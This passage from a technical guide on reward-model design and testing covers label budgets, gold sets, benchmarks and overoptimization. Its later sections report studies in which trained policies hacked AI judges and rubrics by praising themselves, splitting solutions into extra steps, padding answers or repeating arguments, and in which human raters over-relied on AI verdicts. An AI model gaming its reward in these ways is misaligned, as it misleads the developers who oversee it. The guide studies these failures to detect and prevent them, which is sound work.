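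The experiments favour preferences because Dong and colleagues calculated the preferences from the human politeness scores, so none were wrong. The test on real requests also used an initial batch of 1,000 true answers that did not count towards the budget or contribute to the final estimate. PCAL estimates a statistic, so it has not been shown to choose good training data for a reward model.

The free AI labels can also be more useful if they include the model's probability for every category rather than only its top choice. *Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) compared the two in regressions that combined AI labels with a few human ones. Using the probabilities reduced the number of human judgements needed for the same accuracy by 5.7–11.9% for news sentences, 6.8–11.1% for reports of protests, and 0–5.7% for online comments. Without human labels to correct them, the probabilities beat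 the top choices in only five of nine comparisons. The savings are modest and come from regression rather than reward modelling, but storing the probabilities costs almost nothing.

### A plan for 10,000 items

Suppose a developer wants to label 10,000 sentences as accurate or inaccurate, with raters and an AI system like those in the fact-checking study. The time needed is

rater-hours = items × ratings per item / ratings per hour

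In the study's first wave, unassisted raters averaged 25.2 ratings an hour, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. At that rate, having people judge all 10,000 sentences would take 10,000 × 5.5 / 25.2 = 2,183 hours. Raters who saw search results and evidence averaged 14.8 ratings an hour, with 6.42 ratings per sentence. Having them judge only the 15% of sentences on which the AI system is least confident would take 1,500 × 6.42 / 14.8 = 651 hours.

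| Who judges | Rater-hours | Accuracy | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge everything | 2,183 | 80.6% | 8,060 |
| The AI system judges everything | 0 | 87.7% | 8,770 |
| People judge 15% without help | 327 | 89.3% | 8,930 |
| People judge 15% with evidence | 651 | 91.3% | 9,130 |

Sending 15% to assisted people takes 70% fewer hours than having people judge everything and gives about 1,070 more correct labels (660 more with the appendix's figure for human accuracy). Each extra correct label over the AI system alone takes about 1.8 hours of rating.

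The hour estimates are uncertain because raters in later waves averaged only 13 to 14 ratings an hour, and those averages include unassisted groups. At 13 an hour, judging everything would take 4,231 hours and judging 15% with help would take 741, so the saving would be larger. Showing evidence is also harder to justify with experienced raters, because it barely helped them.

The table leaves out some of the spending the plan needs. At 50 runs per sentence, the AI system needs half a million runs. Yin and colleagues' budget includes the cost of preparing each planted error and the bonus for catching it. The random check of the labels that the AI system keeps also takes time.

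Ordinary raters are a poor choice for that check. On the sentences the system kept, it was right about 92% of the time, while a majority of unassisted raters was right about 82% of the time. Most disagreements would therefore be the raters' mistakes. Suppose instead that trained fact-checkers take 10 minutes per sentence and are paid twice as much per hour as ordinary raters. Checking 600 sentences would then cost as much as 200 ordinary rater-hours. That would leave about 1,330 of the 1,532 rater-hours saved.

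### Spending the hours saved

The study suggests that using the 1,330 hours to send people more sentences would achieve little. With unassisted raters, the advantage over the AI system alone disappeared at a confidence threshold of about 74%, when people were judging nearly a third of the sentences. With practised raters who saw evidence, raising the threshold from 62% to 70% increased accuracy only from 90.5% to 90.7%.

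The budget may be better spent on more detailed feedback. Li and colleagues saw gains from as few as 3,000 human critiques. The table shows how many critiques people could write in the remaining hours. The writing times and rates of pay are assumptions.

| Time per critique | Critics earn the same as raters | Twice as much | Four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7,980 | 3,990 | 1,995 |
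| 20 minutes | 3,990 | 1,995 | 998 |
| 30 minutes | 2,660 | 1,330 | 665 |

Three of the nine combinations reach 3,000. If critiques take 10 minutes, the developer can afford to pay critics twice as much as raters, but not four times as much. If they take half an hour, the budget is too small even at ordinary pay. Having three people critique each answer, as HelpSteer3 did, would divide all the numbers by three, and none would reach 3,000. When the budget is too small, the developer could have an AI system write the critiques and pay people to check a sample.

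The comparison is rough because Li and colleagues' critiques compared two answers, while the fact-checking raters judged single sentences. Their dataset was also six times as large as the one in this plan.

A correction usually builds on a critique, so the only extra time it takes is the time needed to rewrite the answer. Suppose a critique takes 10 minutes. If the correction takes 5 more, it is a better use of time than another critique when it improves the reward model more than half as much. If it takes 20 more, it has to improve the model more than twice as much. If both take 10 minutes, the 1,330 hours could cover 6,000 critiques and corrections to 1,980 of the same answers.

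No study covered here measures how much a human correction improves a reward model compared with a human critique, so the developer has to find out with a pilot. A small, rough pilot may be enough. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examined dividing a budget between example answers for a model to imitate and data for reinforcement learning. A wide range of divisions came within 2–10% of the best result, and the range that worked well for a small model also worked well for large ones. If critiques and corrections behave similarly, a developer can try three or four divisions on a small model and choose any that does well.

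### The two choices together

The budget so far covers only a few combinations of feedback detail and AI involvement. For localised labels, the best evidence on how long they take comes from machine translation. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) found that people took a median of 38 seconds per paragraph to mark errors under a detailed scheme and 29 seconds under a simpler one. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan had an AI system mark likely errors before people reviewed the text. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, the labels were of the same quality, and people showed little over-reliance on the AI.

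At the other extreme, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a model to score reasoning steps without human step labels or known final answers. It uses the probabilities an AI judge assigns to the steps as the training signal.

The table below gives the most direct evidence for each combination. Figures in different rows measure different things, so they are not comparable.

| | People alone | People with AI help | People and AI share the work | AI alone |
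|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw verdict | 80.6% accurate by majority (Jain and colleagues) | 84.5% on the hardest sentences (Jain and colleagues) | 91.3% accurate (Jain and colleagues) | 87.7% accurate (Jain and colleagues) |
| Comparison | Raters agree on 73–77% of summary pairs (Lee and colleagues) | No direct evidence | 88–90% accurate reward models, but with simulated people (RLTHF) | Policies as good as with human labels, at a tenth of the price per label (Lee and colleagues) |
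| Localised label | F1 of 56.5 for finding the faulty step (Zhang and colleagues) | Less than half the time per error, in translation (Zouhar and colleagues) | Almost 25% off the budget by skipping translations that the AI system thinks are correct (Zouhar and colleagues) | F1 of 46.5 with an AI judge (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Critique | Fewest bugs caught, fewest invented (McAleese and colleagues) | About as many caught as by AI alone, fewer invented (McAleese and colleagues) | About three points more accurate than labels alone (Li and colleagues) | Many more bugs caught than by people, most invented (McAleese and colleagues) |
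| Correction | Edits can add length as well as fix errors (HelpSteer3), but no accuracy figure | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Slightly worse policies than with AI comparisons (Yu and colleagues) |

The next table turns this evidence into rough expectations. They are judgements, and the row on corrections is the least certain.

| Region of the grid | Accuracy | Cost | Quality of oversight |
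|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts and comparisons from people | Moderate, and extra votes add less than expected | High per label | Independent of the AI system, but people miss plausible errors |
| Verdicts and comparisons from AI | Often better than untrained raters | Lowest | Weak, because the labeller may share the policy's mistakes |
| Verdicts and comparisons from both | Best when people judge the AI system's doubtful items | Moderate | Good on the items people see, and dependent on random checks elsewhere |
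| Localised labels and critiques from people, with or without help | Best for locating errors | Highest, though AI help can reduce it | Strong, because a second person can check the stated flaw |
| Localised labels and critiques from AI | Finds many flaws but also invents some | Low | Easy to inspect, but the stated reason may be wrong |
| Corrections from anyone | Largely unmeasured | High from people, low from AI | Good only if the edit is limited to the flaw |

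No experiment seems to have tested the full grid by training reward models on feedback at several levels of detail, from both people and AI systems, at equal cost. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) comes closest. It collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers from both people and GPT-3.5. The preference implied by each pair of ratings disagreed with the direct comparison 58% of the time for people and 59.4% of the time for GPT-3.5. Some of these disagreements were mild, because a tie in one format and a preference in the other also counted.

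Bansal and colleagues trained reward models only on the AI labels, since they had just 6,000 human ones, so the study does not show whether the better format depends on who gives the feedback. It does show that the evaluation format can change which reward model looks better. The researchers used each reward model to pick the best of several answers, and people then judged the chosen answers against a reference model's. When people made comparisons, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who compares combinations from the grid should therefore judge them all against the same gold labels, and not in the format that one of them was trained on.

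## Testing the reward model and its labels

Gold labels can reveal faults in the training labels, the reward model, the policy and the people who oversee them. Checking these in that order is best, because mistakes in the labels can make a faulty reward model look accurate, and a faulty reward model can make a bad policy look good.

### The labels

A gold set is a few hundred items with carefully made reference labels. Experts should label the items without seeing any AI output, first separately and then together to settle their disagreements. Their initial agreement is also worth recording, because if experts often disagree about a kind of item, a labeller who disagrees with the final label may not be wrong.

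The developer then measures how often each source of labels agrees with the gold set, separately for each kind of item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI judges that decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. The reference was the majority verdict of three frontier models. A "wrong pass" is a criterion that the judge marked as met but the reference did not.

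| AI judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrong passes, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong passes, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-4o mini gave nearly twice as many wrong passes in science as in medicine, a difference that a single overall figure would not show. Wrong passes can also do more harm than wrong fails, because they reward bad answers and the policy can learn to produce more of them. A wrong fail only withholds a reward from a good answer.

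A panel of AI models can't replace a human gold set, because its members may share errors. In *ScalePRM* (2025), Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues labelled 788 steps of mathematical reasoning from 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the AI labels. A single AI verdict matched theirs on 76% of steps, and a majority of 16 verdicts from the same model matched on 89%. The process reward model trained on the majority labels was also better at finding faulty steps, with an F1 of 67.5 compared with 63.9 for the one trained on single verdicts, so the small human check had identified the better labelling method.

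The gold set needs enough items of each kind. If a labeller is right 85% of the time, 300 items measure its accuracy to within about 4 percentage points, but 50 items only to within about 10.

The developer should repeat the check whenever the raters, the AI labeller or its instructions change, and from time to time as the policy's answers change. Keeping half the items and replacing the rest helps explain any difference in the results. A change in results on the old items comes from the labellers, while a change only on the new ones suggests that the answers have become harder to judge. Raters can change a lot with practice, as they did in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues.

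### The reward model

The usual test of a reward model is held-out accuracy, which is how often the model agrees with the labels on comparisons it wasn't trained on. Low accuracy shows that the model hasn't learned the labels, but high accuracy is harder to interpret because the held-out labels contain the same kinds of mistake as the training labels. Suppose 88% of the held-out labels are right and the model agrees with 90% of all the labels. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 78%, if it disagrees only with right labels, to 98%, if it disagrees only with wrong ones. Testing the model on the gold set shows where in this range it falls.

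Public benchmarks allow comparison with other reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 questions in six areas, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of the areas, the reward model scores four answers, of which only one is right, so guessing gives 25%. These are some of the results that Malik and colleagues published:

| Model | Average of six areas | Factual accuracy | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
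|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 84.1% | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% |
| LMUnit (72 billion) | 82.1% | 87.2% | 54.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% |

The model with the best average score is not the best on factual accuracy, so a developer worried about errors like the one about Collins should look at the factual accuracy scores.

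In 2026, Lai and colleagues tested newer models on a version that pairs the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. GPT-5 scored 93.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 92.0%. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because guessing now gives 50%. If its errors were independent, a model that picks the right answer in 93.4% of pairs would prefer it to all three wrong answers about 81% of the time. Stronger models have come out since and may well score higher.

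The benchmark's labels also depend partly on AI. For the factual questions, Malik and colleagues labelled an answer accurate or inaccurate when two language models agreed, and then checked a sample. If both models made the same mistake, the wrong label could count as correct, which is another reason to keep a human gold set.

### Holding style and length constant

A reward model can pass these tests and still care too much about style. To find out, the developer can write a plain and a padded version of each gold answer and score all of them. The scores here are invented:

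| | Plain | Padded with extra detail and bold dates |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A (Collins on the surface) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Answer B (Aldrin on the surface) | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The padded false answer scores higher than the plain true one. On average, the right name adds 0.6 points and the padding adds 0.9, so a policy could gain more from padding than from accuracy. A test that compares only answers of the same style would miss this, because B scores higher than A in both columns.

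*RM-Bench* (2024) applies this kind of test on a larger scale. It caught this problem in the HelpSteer3 model trained on English comparisons.

The size of the reward model may also matter. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length was much more stable.

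### Whether benchmark scores predict a good policy

Benchmark scores are a good guide to how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling, where it only chooses among answers the policy writes. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests. The models' *RewardBench 2* scores correlated with the results at 0.87.

A reward model's benchmark score predicts much less about the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy, or had trained on different kinds of prompt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe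 of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

Other studies also found weak or negative relationships between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. The experiment used another reward model to measure true quality, but the result was similar when a GPT model judged the policies.

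Shang and colleagues offer an explanation. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but reinforcement learning mainly strengthens answers that the policy already tends to write and that score above its average. If a reward model ranks two terrible answers in the wrong order but scores both below the average, training discourages both and the mistake does little harm. Some mistakes even help, because a mistakenly low score for a mediocre answer can stop the policy from settling on it before finding a better one. A measure of accuracy that ignored the harmless mistakes usually predicted the policy's improvement better, but the correlation was still weak.

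For generative reward models, checking the reasons helps much more than checking accuracy alone. Lai and colleagues found a strong link between sound reasons and the quality of the policy. The link also held on two more benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2*, where accuracy alone again predicted policy quality poorly.

A developer can use benchmarks to rule out poor reward models, then train a small policy against each of the two or three best candidates. These trial runs need to be long enough for reward hacking to appear.

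### The policy under optimisation

When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies against small reward models that imitated a large "gold" one, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), while the smaller model's score keeps rising.

The curve for best-of-n sampling, R = d(α − βd), is easier to illustrate because the divergence depends only on n. It is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score changes like this:

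| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The chosen answer's score from the smaller reward model rises with each row, but the answer chosen from 60,000 is hardly better than the one chosen from four. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

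This fall suggests that the reward model has systematic faults, which the policy learns to exploit. Simple random errors would not cause it. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, about half of any gain in the score is real. True quality would then keep rising, though more slowly than the score.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that results from DPO and similar methods fitted a curve of the same form as the one for separate reward models. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

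Outside such experiments, developers have no gold reward model. They can instead save the policy at regular intervals and have an independent judge and some people assess its answers. If the training score rises while these assessments stay flat or fall, the policy is probably exploiting the reward.

### Hacking AI judges and rubrics

Real AI judges have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore added one known bias at a time. The policy's reward was an ordinary AI judge's score, with 0.5 added whenever the answer contained a particular feature, such as praise for itself or certain words.

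The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. Its total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. Training on a medical dataset without the added bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

The hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training for quality also made the feature more common. A trial run of 100 steps would have missed four of the six cases.

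Mahmoud and colleagues studied reward hacking without adding a bias. They trained policies on medical and scientific rubrics, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three models on an independent panel rejected.

| Subject | GPT-4o mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
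|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the apparent progress under the weaker judge was false. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

About a third of the false credits came from criteria with several parts. For example, a judge may pass an answer that names only Armstrong when the criterion asks for both Armstrong and Aldrin. In other cases, the judge credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a statement on the right topic that did not make the required point.

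A better judge does not help if the rubric leaves something out. In medicine, a panel of three models preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without them, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 less accurate and 2.91 less concise. Over 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% went to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. The policy could therefore add doubtful claims with little loss of reward. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific faults, but they did not test this.

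A developer can watch for a warning sign that needs no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer compares how likely it is to write them with the rubric and without it. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns, and when they stop doing so, it is probably time to stop training. In all four main runs, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of when they did.

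Developers can also make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the policy can't rely on the same criteria each time. Hiding 30–50% of the criteria worked best. It raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and those of the judge used in training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training by simulating how a policy might exploit them.

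### Whether finer feedback is harder to hack

Detailed feedback can make reward hacking harder because the judge has to examine an answer more closely, but it can also make hacking easier if the policy earns a separate reward for each part of its answer.

Rahman and colleagues provide evidence for both. They trained a policy on mathematics problems with three versions of a generative reward model, using only each model's final verdict as the reward. The table gives average accuracy on three tests, two of which have only 30 problems each.

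| What the reward model writes before or as its verdict | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only a verdict on the whole solution | 33.5% |
| A verdict on each step, then on the whole | 34.0% |
| A reason and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole | 41.1% |
| No reward model, but a check against the known answer | 38.0% |

Judging the steps separately made almost no difference unless the reward model also had to give reasons. A reward model that did both produced a better policy than checking answers against the known ones.

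The results changed when the step verdicts became part of the reward. In one formula, the reward was 0.4 times the share of correct steps, plus 0.6 if the whole solution was right. A wrong solution with two correct steps out of three earns 0.27. If the policy splits the easy parts into smaller steps, so that 19 out of 20 are correct, it earns 0.38 for the same wrong answer. The policy learned to do this, and the formula produced the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tried. With another formula, the policy learned to put the whole solution into a single step.

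Step rewards can still work with safeguards. The best result, 44.0%, came from using the verdicts to reinforce only correct steps in good solutions and discourage only wrong steps in bad ones. Even this method needed a penalty to stop the policy from adding steps.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute much of the reward hacking to adding up the rewards for each step. In their experiments, summed rewards made training collapse almost immediately because the policy learned to write high-scoring remarks about how to approach a problem without solving it. They instead scored each solution by its worst step, so extra good steps could not make up for a bad one. This matched the results of training on known answers in about 30% as many training steps. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the data reduced hacking further and produced their best model. Some hacking was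 still possible, including through solutions with only one step or none.

Critiques have a similar weakness. When *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* rewarded a model for the share of human arguments it found, the model wrote far too many arguments. Switching to an F1 score penalised irrelevant arguments, but the model began repeating the same argument after long training, so the researchers told the AI judge to check for repetition first.

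Partial credit can also slow learning even when the model isn't hacking the reward. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier, giving half a point for each sometimes taught the model to follow only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could instead teach it to follow both. Partial credit generally worked well when the two were about equally hard.

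The safest use of detailed feedback is to make the overall verdict more accurate. If parts of a response also earn rewards, the policy should not be able to earn more by changing the number of parts.

### Whether people would notice

The last check is on the people who oversee the system. Three useful figures are how often they disagree with the AI system, how often they are right when they do, and what share of the system's errors they catch. Published override rates for reward-model labelling are hard to find, but we can estimate them from Jain and colleagues' fact-checking results for individual raters on the 280 hardest sentences.

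| What raters saw | Disagreed with the AI system | Right when they disagreed | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 42% | 58% | 62% |
| Search results and evidence | 38% | 67% | 64% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 26% | 68% | About 45% |

Only the last group saw the AI system's verdict, so only they could knowingly overrule it. When they disagreed with it, they were right about as often as the evidence group, but they disagreed less often and missed more than half of the system's errors. A developer who tracks only whether overrides are right would not notice this over-reliance. To measure how many errors raters miss, developers need known errors, including planted ones.

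People may also never see a flaw that the AI labeller and the policy share. Other AI judges do not reliably find such flaws. In one run by Wang and colleagues, a policy that had learned to praise itself scored lower than one trained without the added bias on a test of following instructions (23.7 compared with 33.3), but higher on Arena Hard, where an AI model judges the answers (10.5 compared with 8.5). Stronger judges make fewer errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that their strong and weak judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions.

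Agreement between a policy's own answers is also an unreliable reward. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a policy for giving the most common answer among its 16 attempts, it improved at first, but after 150 steps it learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

The developer therefore needs people who have seen no AI verdict to review some of the policy's highest-scoring answers, where exploited flaws are likely to collect. If a flaw affects a share p of these answers and a reviewer catches it with probability c, the chance of finding it at least once in n answers is

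1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ

Suppose a flaw affects 1% of answers and reviewers catch it in 27% of the answers that have it, the rate at which unassisted raters found planted flaws in the study by Saunders and colleagues. Reviewing 300 answers then gives a 56% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and a 95% chance takes about 1,100 answers. If the reviewers have the same blind spot as the AI system, they will miss the flaw however many answers they review. It is therefore better to pay for a few experts who can check the facts than for many reviewers who can't.

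Testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but OpenAI released it anyway. Developers should decide before a review which findings would stop a release, so that noticing a flaw has consequences.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels match the gold set overall but not on one kind of item | The labeller lacks knowledge or clear instructions | Rewrite the instructions, or send those items to experts |
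| Raters' accuracy changes on the same kinds of item | Practice, fatigue or reliance on AI | Retrain the raters or change what they see |
| The reward model does well on held-out labels but badly on gold labels | It has learned the labellers' mistakes | Correct the labels and retrain |
| A padded false answer beats a plain true one | Length or style predicts the training labels | Add pairs in which the plainer answer is better |
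| The benchmark score is good but the policy is poor | The reward model doesn't suit the policy, or chooses for the wrong reasons | Retrain it from the policy's base model, and check its reasons |
| The training score rises while an independent judge's score stays flat | The policy is exploiting the judge's errors | Return to an earlier version, then use a better judge or hide some criteria |
| Judges prefer the new policy only when they use the rubric | The rubric leaves out important faults | Add criteria for false, irrelevant or excessive content |
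| Solutions gain or lose many steps, or critiques repeat themselves | The reward depends on the number of parts | Reward one overall verdict, or the worst step |
| People rarely overrule the AI system and miss known errors | Over-reliance | Hide the verdict at first, and plant errors |
| AI judges find no fault but independent experts do | The labeller and the policy share a flaw | Have experts relabel similar items, then retrain the reward model |
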